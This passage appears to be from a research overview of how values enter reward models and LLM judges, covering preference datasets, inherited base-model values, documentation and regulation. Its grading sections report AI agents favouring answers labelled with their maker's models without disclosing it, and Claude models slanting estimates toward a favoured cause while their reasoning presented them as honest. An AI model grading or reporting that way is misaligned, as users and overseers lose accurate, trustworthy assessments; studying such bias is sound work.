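To compare datasets directly, the researchers had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each for the same set of features. Responses with flippant jokes won more often on Reddit and LMArena but less often in HH-RLHF. Responses that stressed harms and criticism did better on Reddit but worse in Community Alignment. These conflicts don't prove that the groups hold different values, since the same person might enjoy a joke on a forum and resent one from a medical chatbot. But developers often train one reward model on several datasets, and the usual loss treats such conflicts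 as noise. How the reward model scores jokes may then depend largely on how many comparisons each dataset contributes.

LMArena voters understandably prefer answers to refusals, since they wrote the requests themselves. But many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the other answer often contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal counted as the chosen response. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in other abilities. The result doesn't show how much deleting those labels, instead of reversing them, would help.

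Reversing a vote overrules the person who cast it. In one pair where the feature was especially strong, the prompt requested a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten her companions. One model wrote the interview, the other declined, and the voter chose the interview. Some developers would call it harmful and others black comedy. Applying the same reversal to LMArena's chatbot ranking shifted 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet above Gemini 1.5 Pro.

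### Weights for individual annotators

An average can also hide opposing preferences within one dataset. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a feature's weight separately for each person. They assume these weights follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a large τ means annotators disagree about the feature. For answers in prose instead of lists, β was −0.37 and τ was 0.42, nearly twice the next-largest τ. The average annotator disliked prose, but an estimated 18% preferred it.

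The researchers then adjusted this one weight for each annotator, using up to 16 of the person's conversations. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The researchers chose formatting because a mistake about it does little harm, whereas adapting to people's politics could trap them in an echo chamber. That choice is itself a value judgement, but users can easily see and dispute it, which is harder when a model adapts to everything at once.

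Taste for prose differed by age, education and gender, and attitudes to sustainability by country and political leaning. A developer who recruits labelers from other countries could therefore get a different average without changing the instructions or the responses.

### Whether a preference is evidence of a value

The examples in Community Alignment suggest that its 34-point penalty for sustainability partly reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice. The model had instructions to produce answers with diverse values, so it brought up the environment where nobody had asked about it. When a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one response advised renting or buying second-hand clothes for the planet's sake, and annotators probably rejected this as beside the point. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves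 at the political centre or on the left. But the strength of the preference varied with political leaning, so irrelevance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A reward model trained on these choices might mark down sustainability even for a user who wants to cut her carbon emissions.

Yao and colleagues asked more directly how often people choose a response for its values. They took PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects, where such choices should be most common, and had a language model classify the reasons people gave in their written feedback. People cited agreement with the response's values in only 11.4% of the feedback, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factual accuracy and 17.4% for fluency. Many people gave several reasons.

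People did not cite values steadily more often as the values in the two responses grew further apart. When Yao and colleagues sorted the pairs into four equal groups, from the most similar values to the most different, the proportions citing values were 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. Even in the group with the most different values, most people explained their choice in other terms.

The 11.4% includes only reasons that people wrote down and the classifier recognised. Someone who finds a response "more helpful" because it respects her religion might well appear only under helpfulness, so the figure doesn't show that moral and cultural values influenced only one choice in nine. Helpfulness and accuracy are also values in the broad sense. The result is good evidence that preferences are a poor measure of moral and cultural values in particular, which is what many alignment researchers use them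 for.

A clearly stated opinion can leave the value behind it uncertain. Two Re3Culture participants, one from Singapore and one from China, agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about accurate and verifiable information, and the one from China cared about public safety and social order. A reward model trained only on their shared conclusion would have no basis for predicting where they would disagree, such as over a true report that might cause panic.

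Yao and colleagues recommend asking people for their values directly, but the form of the question matters. Participants' answers to a general questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers therefore also had participants rank the values relevant to each question before writing an answer. A language model classified 95.3% of the answers as consistent with the values their writers had chosen, but only 34.9% clearly reflected how the writers had ranked them. A developer who needs to know which value should take priority in a conflict would therefore have to keep the rankings as well as the answers.

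## Values inherited from the base model

Two developers could use the same annotators, instructions and voting rule and still produce reward models that score answers differently. A developer normally takes an existing language model, called the base model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and trains the result on preference data. The base model has already learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. Many open reward models are built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, two families of base models that anyone can download.

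### Scoring every possible word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a way to see what a reward model favours without choosing the test answers in advance. Tokens are the words, word fragments, punctuation and bits of code that a language model handles as units of text. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 has about 256,000. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave the reward model every token in turn as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score.

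Two of the ten open reward models tested came from one developer, who had trained both on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, although "LOVE" was near the top.

In the search, the Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" among the very worst answers, next to fragments of computer code. The researchers think this came from the preference data rather than the base model, because words for minority groups are disproportionately common in the unsafe or rejected responses.

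Considered alone, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. But three of the four Gemma-based models were also near the top of the RewardBench ranking, and similarity in that ranking predicted agreement much better than a shared base model did. The 2025 results were therefore only suggestive, and they were based on very few questions.

### Agency and communion

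Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the idea more systematically, using two word lists from psychology. Agency words, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Psychologists have used such lists to show that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. A preference for one list over the other could therefore affect how a tool scores letters, though the 2026 study did not test such a tool.

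The researchers wrote 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, by combining three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a one-word answer. They compared the typical rank of the agency words with that of the communion words in each of ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma.

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The 2025 study had found that reward models overvalue common words, but that bias alone would not explain the reversal, because it would have favoured the same words for both questions.

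The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Two bell curves that far apart still overlap by about 84%. Llama-based models favoured agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words (3.67 versus 2.33 on average). Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

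The researchers repeated the comparison with 2,040 words for five moral concerns. On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way on both questions, so they may reflect how familiar the words were.

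Fifty-four paraphrases of two questions provide less evidence than 54 different questions would. Model size also complicates the comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the base models should show them too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same difference both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

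They then found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. In the idealised account of training behind the Pell Grant example, a reward r turns a starting model π₁ into a new model π₂:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) × e^(β r(x,y)) ÷ Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

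r(x,y) = (1 ÷ β) × log[π₂(y|x) ÷ π₁(y|x)] + c(x).

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. For any two models π₁ and π₂ that give every answer some probability, a researcher can calculate the implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn π₁ into π₂, even if no one trained π₂ from π₁.

Suppose that Gemma answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 10% of the time, and that Llama answers "love" 20% and "freedom" 40% of the time (these figures are invented). With β equal to 1 and c(x) left out, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is log(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.39 for "freedom" and log(0.2 ÷ 0.6) = −1.10 for "love". But a nonsense token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama would get 6.91, although neither model would ever say it in practice. The researchers therefore multiply each log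 ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

weighted score = ½ × (π₁ + π₂) × log(π₂ ÷ π₁).

With weighting, "freedom" scores 0.35, "love" scores −0.44 and the nonsense token scores almost exactly zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score ranked all ten highest.

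On the real models, the measure ranked "Freedom" first of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model. These models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the difference isn't limited to small models, although this comparison used only the "greatest thing ever" question.

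### Training on identical preferences

In the most direct test, the researchers trained new reward models that differed only in their base model, Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same preferences, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both, and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps to see how the rankings changed.

During training on the 77,000 preferences in the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start and then narrowed. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower. The rankings settled about a third of the way through, before the gap closed, so running the same training for longer would probably not have closed it.

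The researchers also trained models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a second dataset, and added a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table includes two public reward models from another developer for comparison.

| Base models | Number of preferences | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 77,000 | Narrower, but still present |
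| Gemma and Llama | About 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and Llama | About 106,000 | Still present |
| Gemma and Llama (public pair) | More than 630,000 | Large |

Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap did not narrow on the Skywork data. The public pair is weaker evidence than its 630,000 preferences suggest, because its developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the base model's preferences. Together, the runs show that more data can help, but not how many preferences are enough.

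Preference data may be slow to change a model's values because the data contain little information about values. As Movva and colleagues pointed out, a dataset can't show whether annotators value a quality that both responses have equally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 chatbots through training. They asked the chatbots 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Standard preference training usually changed these stances only modestly, and the chosen and rejected responses in the data expressed nearly the same values. With artificial data in which the two responses clearly took different stances, preference training could change the chatbots' stances too. Even with the standard data, one training method raised support for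 action on climate change by 27 percentage points.

Most of the change in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments came earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. On immigration, one Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer after training on real chatbot conversations. When trained instead on synthetic instructions, it became 15 points more likely to express support. Developers often build reward models on language models that have already had this kind of training, so some of the values the reward models inherit may come from another company's choice of examples and not from the pretraining text.

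Christian and colleagues make a strong case for inheritance in the values and models they tested, but they tested little beyond one-word answers. Their 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens that a search procedure had constructed to score highly. Neither result shows how much the base model affects the score of a full paragraph about, say, whether to turn down a promotion to stay near one's parents. The researchers also didn't train chatbots on the competing reward models to see whether people would notice a difference. The models they trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and newer generations have replaced all the base models.

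### A grader that can see whose answer it is

A company that prompts a large language model to act as a judge usually does no preference training of its own. It writes a rubric and accepts whatever other preferences the model has. A preference for the company that made the model could matter commercially, because many users rely on LLM judges to compare products from competing AI companies.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for this with an experiment called Agentic Grading. They gave three AI agents a spreadsheet of ten questions with four answers each and asked them to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers shuffled these labels before each run, so a grader that ignored them would pick each label 25%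 of the time. Each agent graded 2,500 everyday requests and 2,500 mathematical proofs.

All three agents picked the labels of the two larger models, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o, well over 25% of the time. Their preferences between companies were less uniform.

| Grader | Everyday requests | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic) | Favoured Anthropic's label among both the larger and the smaller models | Did so again, with 37% for Claude Opus 3 and 26% for GPT-4o |
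| Codex (GPT-5.4, from OpenAI) | Favoured GPT-4o over Claude Opus 3, with the smaller models level | Favoured GPT-4o-mini over Claude Haiku 3.5, with the larger models level |
| Qwen Agent (Qwen3.6-Max, from Alibaba) | Favoured Anthropic's labels | Favoured Anthropic's labels |

The researchers then gave Claude Code and Codex instructions about fairness along with the everyday requests. Telling the agents to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality" removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An agent that follows the second instruction never sees the labels. A user could instead delete the label column first, which gives the same protection without relying on the agent.

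### How often the models disclosed the bias

None of the agents told the user about the labels' influence. Betley and colleagues had another model check the visible text from all 1,500 grading runs, and it found nothing that mentioned possible label bias or indicated that labels had affected the choices. The published excerpts are mostly brief progress notes, such as the number of rows written to a file, so the agents were silent rather than deceptive. The check did not cover their private reasoning or tool use, but a user who saw only the list of winners and these notes would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

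In the study's other tests, models sometimes did discuss the conflict. One test asked for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the model's own median estimate without the donation, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. They measured

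bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5).

A model whose estimates landed on the good side 90% of the time would therefore score 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about that, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. Because no one can tell which individual estimates were biased, the researchers attributed as much of the bias as possible to runs in which the model admitted it in its reasoning. Even so, much of the bias in the Claude models came from runs in which the model's reasoning presented the estimate as honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause.

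When a user was weighing a job offer from Anthropic and asked for relevant research, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of its responses, compared with only 6.1% when Anthropic was the user's current employer. Its bias was also smaller in the second case. Most other models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time. Such a warning gives the user reason to be careful but doesn't show whether the advice is slanted or by how much.

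The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models and kept the tests that showed an effect, so these figures do not rank companies fairly. A larger question is whether a model's account of its own reasoning can be trusted at all.

### Loyalty or a shortcut to quality

The agents may have had no preference for any company. Outside an experiment, a label naming the model is evidence of quality, because stronger models give better answers on average. A grader with forty answers to read might use the name to save effort, which would easily explain why all three agents favoured the larger models.

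Beliefs about each model's ability explain the preference between companies less well. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate how well each labelled model would do at the two tasks. For everyday requests, Claude rated GPT-4o higher but more often picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3, and GPT-5.4 did the reverse. But on the proofs, Claude's ratings matched its choices. The ratings are an imperfect check, because the researchers asked about one model at a time with reasoning turned off, and the agents may have relied on different beliefs while grading.

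Qwen's preference for Anthropic's labels is harder to explain by loyalty, because none of the labels named a model from Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Qwen may simply have learned that Anthropic's models have a good reputation, and Claude could have learned the same thing. Without a grader known to be neutral, the experiment can't show how much of Claude's preference comes from reputation. The researchers conclude only that the preference may partly reflect loyalty, and they find this more plausible for Claude than for GPT-5.4, which showed no such bias in their other tests.

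Evaluators can remove the influence of a model's reputation by leaving out its name. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story ingredients that the same model or another had picked from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal the source. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality, strictness and two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But when the researchers labeled a selection "your own", it scored an average of 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they attributed it to "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. All ten judges shifted in this direction.

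So a label can change a score even when it names no brand. The model may still be using the label as a shortcut for judging quality, since a leading model could reasonably expect its own work to be better than an unnamed rival's. But in a second test, on research proposals, the "your own" label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility. A simple belief that the model's own work is better wouldn't explain the lower feasibility scores.

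Other experiments suggest loyalty is not the general rule. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* reports that four models agreed on more than 90% of their assessments of unlabelled texts, but agreed much less once the researchers named a source. All four, including China's DeepSeek, marked down texts attributed to a Chinese source. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five smaller open models compared two summaries by the same language model. Labelling one as a language model's work and the other as older software's shifted between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the summary labelled as the language model's. Using the label as a shortcut would explain this well, because language models usually do write better summaries than older software.

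The newest judges show a less regular pattern. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four texts he had written himself and changed only the author named in the filename. Compared with naming a rival model, naming the judge's own family raised the score by 0.05 on a ten-point scale for Gemini 4 Argon, but lowered it by 0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude's small average includes a penalty of 0.56 for a book extract and a bonus of 0.75 for an exam answer. A consistent bias toward its own family would not produce both, nor would a fixed belief about which company's models write best. Popov did find some preference for a judge's own family in a second study, which used texts written by language models.

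A judge model may favour a famous company's answer because of the company's reputation or because that company made the judge. Either way, a small company's excellent answer can lose, and the user gets a score based on the name rather than the answer. The reason matters more to whoever has to fix the problem. Hiding the names should help if the judge relies on reputation, but a judge that favours its maker might still do so when it recognises the maker's style or when the question is about the company.

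### Whose value it is

Suppose a developer builds a reward model on Llama because the licence suits the company and the model does well on benchmarks. The finished scorer ranks "freedom" above "love". Nobody at the company discussed agency or communion, and some of the staff might well have preferred the opposite order. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is as much about values as performance. Under the effects-based definition, they are right about the decision, because the developer could reasonably have chosen Gemma, and a scorer built on Gemma would score some answers differently. How much this matters depends on whether the difference carries over from single words to real answers.

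In Ward's terms, convenience motivated the choice, and a preference for agency was one of its effects, so the choice doesn't show that the developer values agency. The machine-translated health rubric was a similar case.

The supplier may not have chosen the value either. Meta, for example, may never have decided that Llama should favour agency. The evidence is clearer for Claude, because Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the values it wants the model to have. Anthropic writes there that Claude should not privilege the company's interests when helping users, so Betley and colleagues think the bias towards Anthropic was probably unintended. They suggest that the constitution's passages about Anthropic's mission and commercial success could have encouraged it anyway.

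A developer can be responsible for a preference that its scorer inherits from the base model, even if nobody holds that preference. The developer chose the base model, profits from the scorer, and is usually the only party that can replace the model or test the scorer before users rely on it. Once the developer has learned of the preference and kept the model, "we never chose this" is no longer an adequate answer, even if the developer dislikes the preference and kept the model for its price.

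No developer can check for all of a base model's countless preferences, and there is no neutral model to switch to. Replacing Llama with Gemma would exchange one set of preferences for another. A reasonable standard for developers would therefore depend on how foreseeable an effect is and how hard it is to test for. A company that uses Claude to compare Claude with its competitors can easily foresee a conflict of interest, and can test for it by swapping the names on a few hundred answers. But until researchers reported it, the company could hardly have foreseen that models from different families would rank single words differently.

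Inherited values are also a difficult case for retrospective value transparency. A developer could explain honestly and completely why it chose a base model without mentioning the values that came with the model, because those values were not among its reasons. Users would learn about them only if someone had measured their effect on the scores.

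## What documentation discloses

A developer can disclose its values in documents that accompany the data, the model or the scoring criteria. Each kind of document covers different decisions, so a developer could complete one carefully and still leave users unaware of most of its value-laden choices.

### The main kinds of document

In a datasheet, the people who built a dataset explain why they built it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses they advise against. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry. Some of the questions the builders answer are openly ethical, such as whether anyone carried out an ethical review. Bender and Friedman, who proposed similar "data statements" for collections of text, thought a plain description of the data would be enough for readers to work out the likely harms.

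A model card describes a finished model. *MetaGAI* (2026) lists its usual contents as intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations, following Mitchell and colleagues' 2019 proposal. *Position* (2026) points out that neither model cards nor datasheets treat the evaluation procedure as a main subject of disclosure. This is a serious gap for an LLM judge, which consists mostly of its evaluation procedure.

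Documentation formats also vary in length, from one page to more than ten. Raji and Yang (2019) reviewed these formats for the Partnership on AI in *ABOUT ML* and found no record of what people affected by machine-learning systems would like developers to report.

Datasheets and model cards give little space to the reasons for a design. *Learning by Design* (Enni and Assent, 2021) therefore sets out eight questions for developers to answer and justify while designing a model. The questions include what the model should achieve, which examples show the desired behaviour, and how training should compare one candidate model with another. Because developers write down their expectations in advance, others can test them later. For example, many researchers assumed that image-recognition networks learned increasingly complex shapes, until experiments showed that the networks relied heavily on texture.

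Developers can easily complete such a record without mentioning values. Enni and Assent advise that the training objective should reflect the relative importance of different errors. But in their worked example, a program that sorts social-media photos, they justify the objective only by its accuracy and its resistance to overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). They don't mention that it treats all kinds of error alike. This hardly matters for sorting photos, but the same justification in the health scorer's record would hide a decision about which medical errors are worse.

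A published rubric or grader prompt is part of the evaluation model, so readers can see the exact criteria, including any the developer never thought about. Hisada and colleagues could find the Brazilian emergency numbers in HealthBench because OpenAI had published its criteria. Anthropic released its political-bias test under an open-source licence and invited others to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. Amayuelas and colleagues could therefore adapt the grading prompt. However, rubrics seldom include reasons for their criteria, and two graders may apply the same words differently.

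Behavioural specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, describe how a company wants its models to behave. They discuss values much more explicitly than a typical model card does, but they cover a company's models in general, not any particular scorer. Models also do not always behave as intended. In the grading experiment by Betley and colleagues, for example, Claude favoured answers with Anthropic's label despite Anthropic's constitution.

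### Documents for the health scorer

Suppose the company that sells the health scorer publishes all of these documents, and the supplier of its base model publishes a behavioural specification. The entries below are invented.

| Document | Specimen entry | What a reader can see | What a reader would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | "Where physicians disagreed about a criterion, we kept the majority's verdict." | How the company handled disagreement | Whether the minority were more cautious about risk |
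| Model card | "Agrees with physicians on 85% of verdicts. For comparing chatbots, not for treating patients." | The intended use and the company's measure of success | Which mistakes make up the other 15%, and what the scorer rewards |
| Design record | "Nine points for the emergency number, because a missed heart attack is worse than a wasted journey." | The stated reason for a weight | Motives that nobody wrote down |
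| Rubric and grader prompt | "Tells the user to call 192: 9 points." | The exact weight, and a Brazilian number in the Japanese version | Why the company chose nine, and how strictly the grader applies the criterion |
| Base model's behavioural specification | "The model should be honest about uncertainty." | What the supplier wanted from its chatbot | Whether the model grades accordingly, and any preferences the supplier never intended |

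A hospital with only the model card would learn that the scorer usually agrees with physicians, but not that one sentence about an ambulance can decide which chatbot passes. The design record gives a reason for the nine points, though not necessarily the real one. If the product manager chose that figure because she feared lawsuits, she would probably still cite heart attacks, because they justify it better. The translation error appears only in the rubric, where a reader would have to know that Japan's ambulance number is 119 to notice it.

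### Whether engineers notice more with a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet makes its readers more alert to ethical problems. She asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a face-recognition system for a fictional chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. She gave them 171 photos as a sample of the training data and deliberately made the sample unrepresentative, with about 89% of the photos showing people who appeared to be white and 71% showing men.

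Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. In it, Boyd stated that the website the photos came from had mostly white and male users, and that the people in the photos had not necessarily agreed to having them published. She had worried that nobody would read it, but ten of the eleven did. Three complained about its length.

Seven of the 11 engineers given a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of those seven first did so while reading the datasheet. But if datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still appear in about 15% of such experiments, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

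Boyd also concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed problems earlier, meaning that more of them did so during the task rather than in the interview afterwards. She did not compare exact times because some engineers seemed to become concerned gradually.

Boyd asked the engineers directly about ethical or legal problems during the interview, and by the end all but one had named at least one problem. The exception had received a datasheet but had not opened it. So most of the engineers without datasheets could recognise such problems, and the datasheet may mainly have signalled that ethics was part of the job. Boyd suggests that an employer could achieve a good deal by asking engineers about these problems. The timing may also have helped both groups, since the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

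About half of the concerns the datasheet prompted came from technical entries, such as how the photos had been selected. This supports Bender and Friedman's view that description alone can make readers think about ethics. One engineer read the whole datasheet and jokingly dismissed much of it with "don't care", but admitted feeling uncomfortable when reading that no one had analysed the effects on the people photographed.

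Engineers who read the same datasheet applied different values. One thought missing a thief would be worse than flagging an innocent customer. Another imagined the police mistaking an innocent customer's wallet for a gun. Of the engineers who wanted to rebalance the photos, some wanted them to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the US population, and some wanted equal numbers from each group.

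Boyd's engineers had an advantage that most users lack, because Boyd wrote the datasheet herself and included the most important fact about the photos. A company selling a product might leave such a fact out, and a hospital manager might not see why it mattered.

### How much developers disclose

Most published documents are less informative than Boyd's datasheet. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% mentioned interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings.

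*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that nearly all machine-readable inventories of Hugging Face models identified the model, but the largest gaps were in the fields that should come from its model card.

Information about the people behind the data is particularly scarce. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the model cards of 26 models that write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The cards mainly covered five aspects of model and data governance and largely omitted six others, most of them social or labour-related. If developers of reward models document their models the same way, users will seldom learn who chose between the responses or under what conditions. Scores varied mainly between model families, and specialised coding models scored about as well as general ones. This suggests that disclosure depends more on the developer than on the type of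 model.

The largest companies have also become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored major AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions in the new 2025 criteria and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that some companies also disclosed less, and that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies formed three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15.

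These studies mostly measure whether a developer has provided information on a topic, not whether the information is true or reveals the developer's values. A company could earn points for publishing its computing budget without explaining why its reward model penalises refusals.

### Documentation duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act will require much fuller documentation for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include the main design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", what the system is designed to optimise for, how people labelled the data, and how the developer used any pre-trained models. The developer must also describe the system's accuracy for particular groups and any "foreseeable unintended outcomes".

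This comes close to a legal duty of retrospective value transparency, but its purpose is to inform national authorities and the bodies that certify products. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires separate instructions for organisations that use a system. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. They do not have to include the developer's reasons. An employer would learn something about how a hiring tool might affect applicants, but only the authorities could read why the developer had equated a good employee with high sales.

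Both duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Smaller companies may document their systems on a simplified form.

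The duties do not cover a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A developer that launches a hiring tool in early 2027 could keep selling the same version to private employers for years without giving them the instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Most reward models and LLM judges will probably fall outside these rules, because grading a chatbot's answers is not in itself a high-risk use.

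### "Unbiased" AI in US federal purchasing

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to large language models that US federal agencies buy, so it would cover an LLM judge. Agencies can decide whether to apply it to other kinds of model. It repeats two principles from the July 2025 executive order. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers to suit an ideology. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

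The word "intentionally" limits this last rule to judgments the developer meant to build in. A vendor whose judge model picked up a political slant from its base model has not broken the rule, although an agency could still object that the model isn't neutral. Under the exception for accessible judgments, a developer may build in a partisan judgment as long as users can easily see it.

The government's definition of bias also takes a political position. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the executive order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideological agendas agencies should avoid. Axios notes that the order's definition leans towards the government's own position on such disputes. If a developer asks annotators to consider a writer's dialect before labelling a post offensive, as Sap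 and colleagues did, the developer may see this as correcting an error, while an official might see it as a social agenda.

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report violations. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The Office of Management and Budget sets no standard test or pass mark. Since OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests can rank the same models differently, a vendor could choose the definition of bias on which its model does best.

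The requirements cover purchases that agencies have opened to bids or ordered since December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the two principles. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

### Recording values when the effects are unforeseen

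The EU's demand for design reasons resembles a proposal that Selbst and Barocas made in 2018. They argued that people may know which inputs affected a model's output and still be unable to judge whether the model is justified. They therefore proposed that developers document the values and constraints that shaped their definition of the problem, how these influenced the model, and how its outputs feed into decisions. Critics object that developers can document only what they know, and that they don't foresee many of a model's effects on things people care about.

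The proposal works well for problem formulation. At CarCorp, for example, staff could have recorded that they defined a good sales lead as "a person with a credit score over 500", along with their reasons and the alternatives. Any reader could then have seen that the borrower's interests played no part, without the staff having to identify their own values.

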